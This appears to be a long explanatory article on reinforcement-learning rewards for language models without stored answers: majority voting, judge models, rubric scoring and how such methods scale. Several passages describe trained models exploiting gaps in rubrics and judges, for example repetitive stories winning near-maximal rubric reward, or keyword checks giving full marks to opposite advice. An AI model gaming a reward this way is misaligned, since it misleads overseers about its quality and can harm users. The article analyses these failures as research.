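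One result from He and colleagues seems to contradict this. They trained a model on just 32 problems, nearly all of which had a wrong majority answer, and its accuracy on two other benchmarks improved. In general, training collapsed with sets of 512 or more problems but not with sets of up to 128. But on the 32 training problems, the labels were soon all wrong and the model's answers increasingly matched them, much as in the AIME run. Wang and colleagues tested their model on its training questions, whereas He and colleagues used different ones. A model can apparently settle on wrong answers to a few questions and still get better at others.

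### Buying a few known answers

A small test set with known answers could make voting much safer. Shafayat and colleagues suggest keeping one and stopping training when accuracy on it begins to fall. This would preserve the best version of the model, though it wouldn't make the model improve for longer.

A developer could also pay for known answers to some of the training questions. Choosing the questions with the closest votes, where the label is least certain, would miss the false majorities that win easily, and by the end of the AIME run almost every label was one of these. The misdirection formula suggests looking for mistakes that recur across many questions, such as a common misconception, because these don't cancel. Checking a random sample of questions would be a reasonable way to find them, though the experiments described here didn't compare ways of choosing questions.

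### The need for an answer that can be counted

Voting removes the need for a stored answer, but a program still has to extract a final answer from each output and decide which answers are the same. If three outputs say "72", two say "six dozen" and four say "24", a program that doesn't treat "six dozen" and "72" as the same answer will choose 24. He et al. note that voting suits math because math answers have a clear format, while many general tasks have no suitable rule for comparing outputs.

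Ten replies to the teacher's letter would all be worded differently, so each would get one vote. A developer could have a model group the replies by the plan they recommend and count the replies in each group. If seven replies recommended the evening course, training would make that recommendation more common, whether or not it suited her.

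## Scoring answers that have no short correct form

Even without votes to count, a developer may be able to compare replies to the teacher's letter with a reference, such as a career adviser's own reply or a list of points that a good reply should cover. Researchers have turned both kinds of reference into rewards, and have also had models judge their own replies without one. Rewards that depend less on a known answer suit more tasks but tend to be easier to exploit.

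### Comparing an answer with a reference

Some questions have a correct answer that takes a sentence or two to state. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, collected school math problems with reference answers averaging 34 to 54 words, and college exam questions from at least 48 subjects with the multiple-choice options removed. By their count, rules could verify only 60.3% of the math answers and 45.4% of the college exam answers.

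Su and colleagues gave a judge model the question, the last step of the output and the reference answer, and asked whether the answers matched. The reward was either the verdict (1 or 0) or the probability the judge assigned to a match, such as 0.7. Judges agree well when they have a reference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) above 0.86 on both sets. To save compute, Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 of the larger Qwen model's verdicts.

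The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B with one of the three reinforcement learning algorithms they tried.

| | Math | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 45.7 | 23.1 |
| Rule-based reward | 58.5 | 26.3 |
| Small judge, verdict as reward | 63.0 | 28.1 |
| Small judge, probability as reward | 62.9 | 30.0 |

More data widened the gap between the small judge and the rule. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 questions raised the college score from 30.8% to 35.0% when the small judge gave the reward, but lowered it from 26.2% to 16.9% when the rule did. The rule was crude, though, and only checked whether the output contained the reference text. More seriously, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the tests and also produced the verdicts used to train the small judge, so the reward and the test score probably share some mistakes.

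Even with a reference, whether two answers match can depend on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which match if the question allows an approximation but not if it asks for an exact value. The system records a checker's recurring mistakes as editable rules, and adopts a rule only if it causes no new errors on earlier cases.

This kind of check works better for a medical exam than for the teacher's letter, where it would give 0 to a good argument for any plan the adviser didn't recommend.

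### Rewarding reasoning that makes the reference likely

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, do without a judge. (They are not the group behind *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*.) In their method, VeriFree, the model writes its reasoning, and a program then puts the reference answer where the model's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the model assigns to the reference at that point:

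$$R(z) = p(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is the reasoning and $y^*$ is the reference answer. Suppose the model writes three chains of reasoning about Natalia's clips, and each chain's reward is the probability the model then gives to the reference answer, 72. The first chain adds 48 and 24 and gets a reward of 0.95. The second is muddled and gets 0.40, and the third omits April and gets 0.02. Each chain's advantage is its reward minus the average of the other two, which gives +0.74, −0.085 and −0.655. Training therefore makes the first chain more likely and the other two less likely. It also makes the reference answer more likely after each chain, in proportion to that chain's reward.

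An answer sampled after the first chain and then checked would be marked correct 95% of the time. VeriFree uses the 0.95 probability directly, which gives the same result on average with less noise, as long as only one wording counts as correct.

Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree to train Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a trained judge checked the answers. For the smaller models, the two methods were within half a point of each other. On GSM8K, however, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 76.2% with VeriFree and 81.7% with the judge.

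The assumption that an answer has only one correct wording can fail even for short answers. In one training example, the model answered "Cepheid variables" and the reference was "cepheid variable stars". The reward depends only on the probability the model assigns to the reference wording. Adding other correct wordings to a math dataset improved the results slightly. The main experiments mostly avoided this problem by using only references shorter than seven tokens. Zhou and colleagues also tried a dataset with some longer references, and the MMLU-Pro score barely changed.

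Reference answers that are whole paragraphs also cause a numerical problem. Suppose a reference has 200 tokens, and one chain of reasoning gives them a typical probability of 0.80 each while a better chain gives 0.82. The probabilities of the whole text are about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, both so close to zero that VeriFree would learn almost nothing from the difference. Their logarithms, −44.6 and −39.7, are easy to tell apart.

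JEPO, which Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, uses the logarithm. A refined version averages the probabilities from several chains before taking it:

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(y^* \mid x, z_i)\right)$$

On held-out MATH problems, this version did about as well as reinforcement learning with an answer check. JEPO also beat supervised fine-tuning on mathematical proofs, but the measure was the likelihood the trained model assigned to reference proofs, which doesn't show whether its own proofs were valid.

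JEPO also trains the model to give the reference answer after every chain, including bad ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends in "a total of 7 apples" when the correct answer is 6. JEPO still trains the model to answer 6 after that reasoning, while VeriFree gives the chain little weight because it makes 6 unlikely. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 with JEPO on their web questions, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing and the model ended up worse than before. On cleaner math data, JEPO scored 83.0% on MATH-500, against 84.6% for VeriFree and 83.8% for an answer check. The collapse may not be a fair test of JEPO, because Zhou and colleagues describe the training on the reference answer with a weight of 1, while Tang and colleagues found that the weight should be 0.01 or less for short answers.

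Probability rewards barely improved poetry in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), which tested two of them on a 7-billion-parameter model with human poems as references. GPT-5 scored the model's poems at 54.0 out of 100 before training and 55.4 after. The small gain isn't surprising, because planning a poem well does little to help a model predict the exact words of somebody else's poem.

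### Learning to pass for an expert

The simplest way to make preference labels from expert answers is to always prefer the expert's answer to the model's. Cai and colleagues tried this with three rounds of DPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model's math accuracy fell from 44.2% to 36.9%.

RARO trains a critic along with the model. The critic receives an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. It gets 1 point for identifying the expert's answer, and the model gets 1 point when the critic picks the wrong one. A single language model plays both roles.

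Allowing ties lets the game continue when the answers are equally good. In the best-performing math setting, a tie gave the critic 0.55 points and the model 0.6. A critic that is 50% sure would average 0.5 points by guessing, so it earns more by declaring a tie, and the model still gets a steady reward. Removing the tie option lowered the smallest model's math accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%.

The next table compares RARO with other training methods. In Countdown, the model has to make 24 from four whole numbers. The last column shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

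| | Countdown (1.5B) | Math problems (7B) | Poems (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Probability reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Answer check | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

The critic did nearly as well as the answer check on Countdown, where it is easy to see whether an expression equals 24. It was almost nine points behind on the math problems, where it may have to solve the problem to identify the expert's answer. The poetry result is impressive for such a small model, although the model lost three out of four comparisons.

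The critic can use any difference between the two answers, even one unrelated to quality. If the adviser signs all her letters, the critic can look for a signature, and the model will learn to sign its own. The critic then has to find another difference. This gives RARO an advantage over a fixed judge, which would keep rewarding the signature. But the critic can also lose the ability to spot differences it used earlier, so Cai and colleagues kept showing it earlier answers. Without these, the smallest model's accuracy on the math problems fell to 35.4%.

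### Extracting checks from a reference text

Jiang and colleagues turn a reference text into small checks that a program can run. A language model lists the key points of a good answer and picks out the reference's keywords for each point. It also writes short programs that test for features such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score. For each key point, the content score is

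$$\frac{\text{length of the longest keyword sequence in both texts}}{\text{number of keywords in the longer list}}$$

The keywords in the shared sequence must appear in the same order in both texts, but other keywords may come between them. Suppose the adviser's reply mentions "savings", "evening course" and "six months" in that order. An output that mentions "evening course", then "savings", then "six months" shares a sequence of two, so it scores 2/3. An output that uses every keyword twice scores at most 3/6, so repeating keywords doesn't help. But "Spend your savings, skip the evening course and resign within six months" gets full marks even though it gives the opposite advice.

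Qwen2.5-3B averaged 31.1 on the open-ended benchmarks after training with this reward, compared with 26.7 after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 references and 30.5 after fine-tuning on 100,000. A probability reward reached 27.5, much better than the poetry result would suggest, but this pretrained model had a lot to gain from almost any training. The instruction-tuned version rose from 29.3 to 36.4 with the extracted checks and to 33.7 with a reward model.

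The checks add only 0.71% to the compute that training with random rewards takes. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, so the reward also favors text that resembles GPT-4o-mini's writing. A related model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged one of the benchmarks and might have scored that style higher.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a list of written criteria by which a judge model scores an output. It doesn't need a reference answer. Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. A rubric might look like this:

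| Criterion | Points | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | 5 | yes | yes |
| Recommends speaking to a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | yes | yes |
| Suggests a usually safer painkiller and gives a dose limit | 3 | no | yes |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 2 | no | yes |

The score is the number of points earned divided by the total, so A gets 8/13 = 0.62 and B gets 1. But suppose B also tells him that taking two ibuprofen tablets tonight won't hurt while he waits for the pharmacy to open. B still gets full marks, although following its advice could put him in hospital. The developer can subtract 10 points for recommending ibuprofen, which lowers B's score to 3/13 = 0.23, but they have to think of that mistake first.

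For the teacher's letter, one criterion might be whether the reply asks about her savings, and another whether it explains the risks of the plan it recommends. A reply recommending either plan could then earn full marks.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned rubric scoring into a training method. A strong language model writes the rubrics before training. A judge model then reads the prompt, the output and the rubric, and returns a score between 0 and 1, which is used as the reward. The judge is often larger than the model being trained, so the method usually requires access to a stronger model.

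When a rubric stays fixed, a model can learn to exploit its gaps over the course of training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories using a fixed rubric. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its starting version fluctuated without consistently improving. The trained model repeated phrases more often, and some stories contained stray words in other languages. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-3B scored 28.3 on the open-ended benchmarks when trained with a judge that used checklists, and 28.8 when trained with an ordinary reward model.

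### Adding one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues try to prevent this problem by changing the rubric during training. They rely on the generation-verification gap, which is how much better a model is at recognising good outputs than at producing them. To measure it, they had Qwen3 models write several stories and choose the best one. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to an unselected one more than half the time, even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

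Their method, RcRL, uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. For each prompt, the model in training writes eight outputs, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time. An output's score on a criterion is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Training starts with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. With $k$ criteria in use, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{2}W_k + \frac{1}{2(k-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{k-1} W_m$$

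where $W_m$ is the share of comparisons won on criterion $m$, and $k$ is the newest criterion. For example, an output that wins five comparisons on the first criterion, four on the second and two on the newest gets 0.25 × 5/7 + 0.25 × 4/7 + 0.5 × 2/7 ≈ 0.46.

The interval of 100 steps came from an experiment in which each model was trained on one criterion, such as plot coherence. The models kept improving on their criteria, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

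On FictionBench, a benchmark that uses GPT-5.2 to compare stories, the win rate of RcRL-trained Qwen3 models over their own untrained versions rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. Llama-3.2-3B's win rate over its untrained version was 76.4%. The trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 won 40.0% of comparisons with the untrained 8-billion one, up from 12.1%, and 27.9% with the untrained 14-billion one, up from 1.8%.

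Three professional annotators also preferred the new stories. Each compared 500 pairs of stories from the 4-billion-parameter model, and they chose the trained version's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance. This is better evidence than most work on open-ended training offers.

The method combines two changes, and the experiments on Qwen3-4B separate them. The table gives win rates on FictionBench.

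| | Absolute scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric from the start | 57.5 | 69.6 |
| One criterion added at a time | 55.7 | 73.9 |

For fiction, most of the benefit came from comparing outputs in pairs. The order of the criteria didn't need careful planning, since three random orders reached 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%.

The pattern was different on HealthBench, a benchmark of conversations about health. The fixed rubric raised the score by 8.3%, adding criteria gradually raised it by 13.4%, and also using pairwise comparisons raised it by 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues point out that many health criteria are fairly easy to verify, such as whether a reply lists side effects, so absolute scores already work well. A separate rubric for each question raised the score by 13.5%, close to RcRL's result with 13 general criteria. But Motwani and colleagues derived those 13 criteria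 from HealthBench's own grading rubrics, so the training criteria resembled the ones used in the test.

RcRL also requires many comparisons. Eight outputs make 28 pairs, so with 13 criteria the judge makes 364 comparisons per prompt. A tournament could reduce this number. For long tasks such as writing a research report, Motwani and colleagues propose training on the early stages first, using criteria for the choice of sources before criteria for the finished report. They haven't tested this yet.

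### Models that judge themselves

Using a model as its own judge predates RcRL. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a model rank several of its own responses, then made a preference pair from the best and the worst. This needs no reference or separate judge, but the model has the same blind spots when judging as when writing. According to Motwani and colleagues, standard self-improvement methods level off or collapse within 50 to 250 steps, while RcRL was still improving after 1,000.

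RcRL keeps the judge frozen and gives it narrower questions. Another variant replaces the written verdict with the reward implicit in DPO. A third approach improves the judge itself. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on its own most consistent verdicts, without human labels.

The judge compares the same two responses eight times, writing a critique and a verdict each time. A verdict for the first response counts as −1, and a verdict for the second counts as +1. The method adds the average verdict to the average label from earlier rounds, scored the same way, and a positive sum gives the new label to the second response. For example, if five of the eight verdicts favor the first response, the average verdict is −0.25. If three of the four earlier labels favored the second response, the average label is +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the second response gets the new label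 even though most of the current verdicts favor the first. Verdicts that match the new label receive a reward, and critiques that resemble the others receive a small bonus.

The judge based on Qwen3-8B improved from 70.9% to 73.5% on average across five benchmarks of preference judgements. Training on a plain majority vote reached 71.7%, and reinforcement learning with human-annotated labels reached 72.5%. These benchmarks test only the judge's choices, so they don't show whether a model trained with the judge's rewards would write better answers.

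A consistent judge can also be biased. A judge that favors whichever response comes first will change its choice when the order changes, and Liang and colleagues report that their training reduced this problem. But a judge that always prefers the longer response is consistent, so the same training could strengthen that preference.

### Biases that training exploits

Length is the easiest bias to correct because a program can measure it. The judge-based training that Zhou and colleagues compared with VeriFree subtracts from the reward 0.05 times the difference in length between the answer and the reference, with the difference capped at 10. A correct answer can therefore lose half its reward for being longer or shorter than the reference. This penalty is reasonable for short phrases but would be a poor rule for advice, where a longer reply may contain a warning someone needs.

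Preferences for a certain style are harder to remove. Motwani and colleagues tested their story models with three outside judges on another writing benchmark, Creative Writing V3. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model to the original.

| Judge | Fixed rubric | RcRL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.1 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.9 | 65.4 |

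All three judges ranked RcRL first, but Claude's judgments showed almost no benefit from the fixed rubric. When Claude scored the stories individually instead of in pairs, its average for RcRL was 40.0 out of 100, slightly below the original model's 40.8. A developer who used only GPT-5.2 as a judge would have thought both methods worked much better.

In RcRL, adding the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model cut the win rate on FictionBench from 73.9% to 50.5%, removing nearly all of the improvement. Comparing outputs in pairs and changing the criteria worked better than the penalty in these experiments.

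Neither repair helps with a fault that the judge doesn't detect. If the judge can't recognize that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, it may rate the output that recommends two ibuprofen tablets higher on every criterion. Catching that mistake requires a pharmacist, or a judge that has more knowledge than the model it is training.

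## Whether the gains persist as models grow

The rubric-trained story models improved more at 14 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion, but *ACC-Collab* tested nothing larger than 8 billion, and the leading models are probably far larger. A method might still help with a larger starting model, longer training, repeated questions or harder questions, and it can easily help in one of these cases but not another. Pang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model gained 17.5 points in its first round of training and 0.5 in its fourth, so their method works on a fairly large model, but repeating it on the same questions eventually adds little.

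### Points gained near the ceiling

A model that improves from 50% to 75% gains 25 points, and one that improves from 90% to 95% gains only five. Yet both have halved their errors. Larger models usually start with higher scores, so a comparison in points can make a method look as if it stops working at scale when it has only run out of errors to remove. The share of errors removed avoids this problem:

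$$\text{share of errors removed} = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{100 - \text{before}}$$

This measure isn't neutral either, because the last few errors tend to be the hardest, and some may come from mistakes in the stored answers, which a model shouldn't learn to match. It is safest to compare models with similar starting scores, or else to calculate both measures.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, trained two Qwen3.5 models to operate a computer, using programs to check whether each task was done. (They are not the group that studied majority-vote labels.) On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the model with 35 billion parameters improved from 54.5% to 62.1%, and the one with 397 billion from 62.2% to 72.6%. The larger model gained more points and removed a larger share of its errors, 28% against 17%. On WebArena, a browser benchmark kept out of the training,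 the smaller model gained more, with 3.7 points against 2.0, or 6% of its errors against 4%. Both models were first trained on successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the gains may not come from reinforcement learning alone.

### Larger starting models

The most direct test of model size comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They used GRPO to train seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 math problems with known answers. They repeated each configuration three times and tested the models on 500 held-out problems. Their results fit a simple formula:

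$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

$L$ is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, $X$ is the amount of compute or data, and $N$ is the number of parameters. $E(N)$ sets the starting level for each model size, and the slope $k(N)$ measures how fast a model learns. Ten times as much compute multiplies the error rate by $10^{-0.1}$, or about 0.79, when the slope is 0.1, and by about 0.63 when the slope is 0.2.

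The slope increases with model size but can't exceed $K_{\max}$. A model with $N_0$ parameters has half the maximum slope, a model three times as large has three-quarters of it, and a model nine times as large has 90%. In the experiments, larger models learned more from the same compute and the same number of problems, but the slope improved little beyond 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter model at equal compute because it could take more training steps.

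Tan and colleagues used the smaller models' results to predict how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn, and the prediction was close. The same formula fit Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, which is reassuring because the Llama and Qwen families had responded so differently to random rewards. The largest Llama reached only about 50% on the test problems, though, and the largest Qwen about 59%. The trend also holds only for math. Training barely improved code and science scores, and on logic puzzles the larger models got worse.

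Size is only part of what makes a starting model strong. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) also varied the amount of pretraining. They used chess because doing this with ordinary language models would be very expensive. They pretrained small models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward only if it found every correct move.

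Models with more pretraining scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. The speed of improvement rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on math, starting from checkpoints with 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

They also asked how to divide a fixed budget between the two stages. A small budget was better used on pretraining. For pass@1, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget for the 20-million-parameter chess model grew. For larger chess models, pass@16 hardly changed during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell, so more pretraining was often the better way to raise it. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent,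 although on hard puzzles the chess models learned some correct moves they had almost never played before.

### When the model does the checking

The case for larger gains at scale is different when the model labels its own outputs. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the generation-verification gap by sampling 128 outputs per question, having the same model rate each one, and keeping only those it rated well. If $a_{\text{all}}$ is the accuracy of all the outputs and $a_{\text{kept}}$ the accuracy of the ones the model kept, then

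$$\text{gap} = a_{\text{kept}} - a_{\text{all}}, \qquad \text{relative gap} = \frac{a_{\text{kept}} - a_{\text{all}}}{1 - a_{\text{all}}}$$

If 60% of a model's outputs are correct and 70% of the ones it keeps are correct, the gap is 10 points. The relative gap is those 10 points divided by the 40% of outputs that are wrong, or 25%. If 96% of a model's outputs and 97% of the ones it keeps are correct, the gap is one point, but the relative gap is still 25%.

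On math problems, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, at least when the model reasoned before scoring each output from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of that compute, with a different slope for each model family. The absolute gap showed no such trend. For Qwen-2, it was 2.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.1 at 72 billion, because the larger model had fewer errors left to catch.

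If training works well, a model trained on the outputs it kept should end up about as accurate as those outputs, so a larger relative gap predicts that a round of self-training will remove a larger share of the errors. Very small models may gain nothing, since nearly every self-checking method produced a gap of zero or below for models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B.

The prediction doesn't apply to training on known answers, because checking an output against a stored answer works the same way for models of any size. The prediction also fails for some tasks. On factual questions, the gap stayed below one point even at 72 billion parameters, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained anything. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and selecting its best-rated outputs added 17 points.

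Larger models also don't keep improving through self-checking for more rounds than smaller ones. When Song and colleagues repeated self-checking on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. Pass@k for large k fell too, as it often does in RLVR.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found that self-checking helps most when the vote is close. Their method, TTRL-CoCoV, combines self-checking with majority votes. If at least 40% of the outputs agree, the method uses the most common answer as the label. Otherwise, the model tests each of the five leading answers eight times by putting it back into the problem, and only answers that pass more than half their tests can become the label. For example, if 24 has 35% of the votes and passes three tests, while 72 has 30%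 and passes six, the label is 72. If no answer passes more than half its tests, the method skips the question. The method also trains the model to check better, and it rewards solutions of unusual length when agreement is high, to keep the outputs varied.

The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, mostly math, for two Qwen3 models.

| | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.3 | 31.1 |
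| Majority votes (TTRL) | 32.7 | 38.2 |
| TTRL-CoCoV | 42.5 | 44.4 |
| Known answers (GRPO) | 45.6 | 50.6 |

The two models start from almost the same score, so the ceiling doesn't distort this comparison. Every method gained more at 8 billion parameters. At 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, TTRL-CoCoV raised pass@1, but its pass@k results were mixed, with small losses on two of the four benchmarks. Li and colleagues conclude that the method's benefits grow with model size.

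TTRL-CoCoV's lead over plain voting shrank from 9.8 points at 4 billion parameters to 6.2 at 8 billion, because plain voting worked much better in the larger model. The advantage of training with known answers over TTRL-CoCoV doubled from 3.1 to 6.2 points. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and at 4 billion parameters, TTRL-CoCoV with an extra training stage outperformed training with known answers on three of the benchmarks. Still, these results don't suggest that larger models benefit less from known answers.

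### More training compute

For a single model, the question is how far more training can raise the score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit a curve that levels off:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the success rate after an amount of compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting rate, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is. For example, a model with a starting rate of 30%, a ceiling of 60%, a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 2,000 GPU-hours and a $B$ of 1 reaches 45% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 4,000, 54% after 8,000 and about 57% after 16,000. Each doubling takes twice as much additional compute as the last one and soon adds less.

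Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on their experiments, which were mostly on math. In the largest, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Such curves let researchers compare methods without running each one to the end, which is useful because some methods that lead early level off at lower performance.

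The ceiling depends on the whole training setup as well as the model. In one early setup, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer outputs also raised it, though they slowed progress at first. A larger starting model helped too. Llama-4 Scout, which uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and had a much higher ceiling. But the two models differ in more than size, so this comparison isolates the effect of size less well than the one within the Qwen2.5 family.

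Over a limited range, a levelling curve can look almost identical to Tan and colleagues' straight line. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fit both a levelling curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and both fit very well. When they continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run on math problems alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included 5,000 coding problems levelled off. Forecasts for coding and planning benchmarks were less reliable than those for math.

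A developer who sees steady improvement for a few hundred steps can't tell whether the gains are about to level off. When a run stops improving, the developer may also wrongly conclude that the model has reached its limit, when the training questions may have nothing more to teach it.

### Going over the same questions again

Repeating questions does little harm up to a point. Tan and colleagues kept the total number of training examples fixed and used smaller sets of problems more often. Using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference to the final error rate, but at 100 times the model overfitted. Reinforcement learning may tolerate this much repetition because the model writes new solutions on every pass.

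Training on a fixed set of problems eventually yields little further improvement. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model from the prolonged-training work described earlier, had trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems when its progress stalled. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems added 0.49 points to its average on six reasoning benchmarks. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) instead trained it on new problems from 400 programs, and it gained 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. This suggests the model had stalled at least partly because it lacked suitable problems, and not only because it had reached the limit of its ability.

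Each program in RLVE generates problems of one type and checks the answers. For example, one produces lists of numbers to sort and makes the problems harder by lengthening the lists. The program starts with the easiest problems and moves up a level once the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the current hardest level. It also drops the easiest levels as it goes, so the model keeps getting problems it solves only some of the time.

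Zeng and colleagues compared this with fixed ranges of difficulty. When the hardest problems in the range were fairly easy, the model mastered them and stopped learning. When the range extended to very hard problems, most groups of outputs got identical marks and gave no signal. They also trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 types of problem and tested them on 50 other types. The models trained on more types consistently did better. A single program can generate unlimited problems, so the number of problems can't explain the difference.

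This is good evidence that new questions can restart progress in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The other models in the experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how much a far stronger model would learn from the same 400 programs.

### The supply of hard questions

A stronger model needs harder questions, because it learns nothing from a group in which every output is correct. Few people can write a question that the best models can't answer, and fewer still can establish the correct answer, so known answers could become scarce just when they would be most useful. Such questions are already expensive to produce. According to Zeng and colleagues, DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult math problems, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. Wang and colleagues estimate that an expert needs hours to write one computer task by hand, with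 its starting files and a program to check the result. They think the supply of checkable tasks has repeatedly been what limited progress in other areas too.

Generated tasks weaken this argument, because the person who writes the program doesn't have to solve the problems. The program can start with an answer and build a problem from it. For example, it can make a Sudoku puzzle by blanking out cells in a completed grid, then check any solution against the rules. It can also differentiate a function and ask the model to recover the original, which can be very difficult even though differentiating is routine.

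*CUA-GYM* applies a similar idea to office software. One AI agent builds the starting state of a task and a correctly finished state. Another writes the program that checks for success, without seeing how the first agent built them. The two keep revising until the check accepts the finished state and rejects the starting one. A filter then removes unclear or impossible tasks. This produced 32,112 tasks in 110 applications, most of them imitation websites that AI agents had also built. As with RLVE, variety helped, since going from 10 to 80 applications brought gains that more practice in the same applications didn't.

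People still do much of the work in generating tasks. Zeng and colleagues built their 400 programs by hand after finding that leading models often wrote ambiguous problems or unreliable checks. Generated tasks also favor problems that are easy to construct backwards from their answers, which may not be the problems people need solved. For example, no program can start from good career advice and work back to the teacher's letter.

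Formal proof checkers such as Lean go further in one respect, since somebody has to state the theorem correctly but nobody has to know a proof in advance. The difficulty of the questions therefore has no obvious limit. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with no earlier proof to compare it with.

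The proof shows what a leading model can do with a mathematician's guidance in a field where answers can be checked formally. It gives little evidence of how much of that ability came from training on checked answers, because the model's size, pretraining and other post-training may also have contributed. Separating these effects would require comparing the model with a version that was not trained on checked answers.

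### Testing a small-model method at larger sizes

For a method like *ACC-Collab*, the missing experiment is fairly easy to describe. It needs one model family with a wide range of sizes, such as the Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and a second family to make sure that the result isn't peculiar to the first. At each size, researchers would compare four versions with the same training compute where training is involved:

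- a team of untrained models that discuss each question;
- a team trained with *ACC-Collab*;
- a team trained on the same pairs with the preference labels assigned at random;
- a single model trained with ordinary RLVR and allowed as many output tokens per question as the teams.

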